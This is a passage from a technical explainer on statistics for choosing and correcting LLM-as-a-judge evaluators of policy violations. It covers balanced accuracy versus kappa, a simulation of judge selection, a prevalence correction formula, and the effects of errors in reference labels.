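In the paper's second example, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and judge B catches 40 with none. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. But to tell a violation rate of 15% from one of 25%, the team would need about 2,000 responses per model with judge A and only 1,500 with judge B. The paper recommends balanced accuracy for this task, yet the judge with the lower balanced accuracy is better at it.

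Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates were between 1% and 50%. They checked how often each statistic selected the judge that ranked the models best.

| Statistic | Best judge selected | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| F1 averaged over both labels | 70.7% | 0.049 |
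| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 for violations | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The simulation gave each judge a random sensitivity and a random false-alarm rate between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The current language models a team would choose among vary much less. The simulation also didn't include kappa, and the main text and the appendix give different sample sizes. The simulation is fair evidence against selecting a judge by accuracy or F1 when violations are rare, but it doesn't settle the choice between balanced accuracy and kappa.

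For a content filter, the counts are more useful than any of these statistics. In the first example, switching from judge B to judge A catches 16 more violations and causes 64 more false alarms, or four false alarms for each extra violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does, which neither kappa nor balanced accuracy reflects.

### Correcting the rate, and errors in the reference

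A team that wants to know one model's violation rate can correct the judge's figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model's true rate is 10%, the measured rate would be about 20.6% with judge A from the first example and about 12.4% with judge B. The formula corrects both to 10%. This correction assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new responses as on the reference set, which may not hold if the judge favours models related to itself.

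The team also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the judge is right on 90% of items with one label and 70% of those with the other. In that case, the team needs about 200 human-labelled items, split evenly between the labels, to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that labelling more items with whichever label contributes more to the uncertainty can narrow the interval further.

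The correction and balanced accuracy both assume that the reference labels are right. When violations are rare, even modest errors in the reference distort the results badly. Suppose 8.3% of responses are violations, the reference mislabels a random 10% of all responses, and a judge makes no mistakes. More than half of the responses that the reference labels as violations are actually not violations, so the perfect judge appears to catch only 45% of them. Its measured specificity is 99% and its balanced accuracy is 0.72, lower than either judge's in the first example.

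Balanced accuracy is independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are correct, because errors in them would make the judge's apparent sensitivity change with prevalence. A team therefore needs to know how reproducible the reference labels are before interpreting a judge's score. Kappa and alpha can help answer this question about interchangeable raters, provided the team measures agreement between separate references made in the same way, such as the consensus labels of two expert panels.
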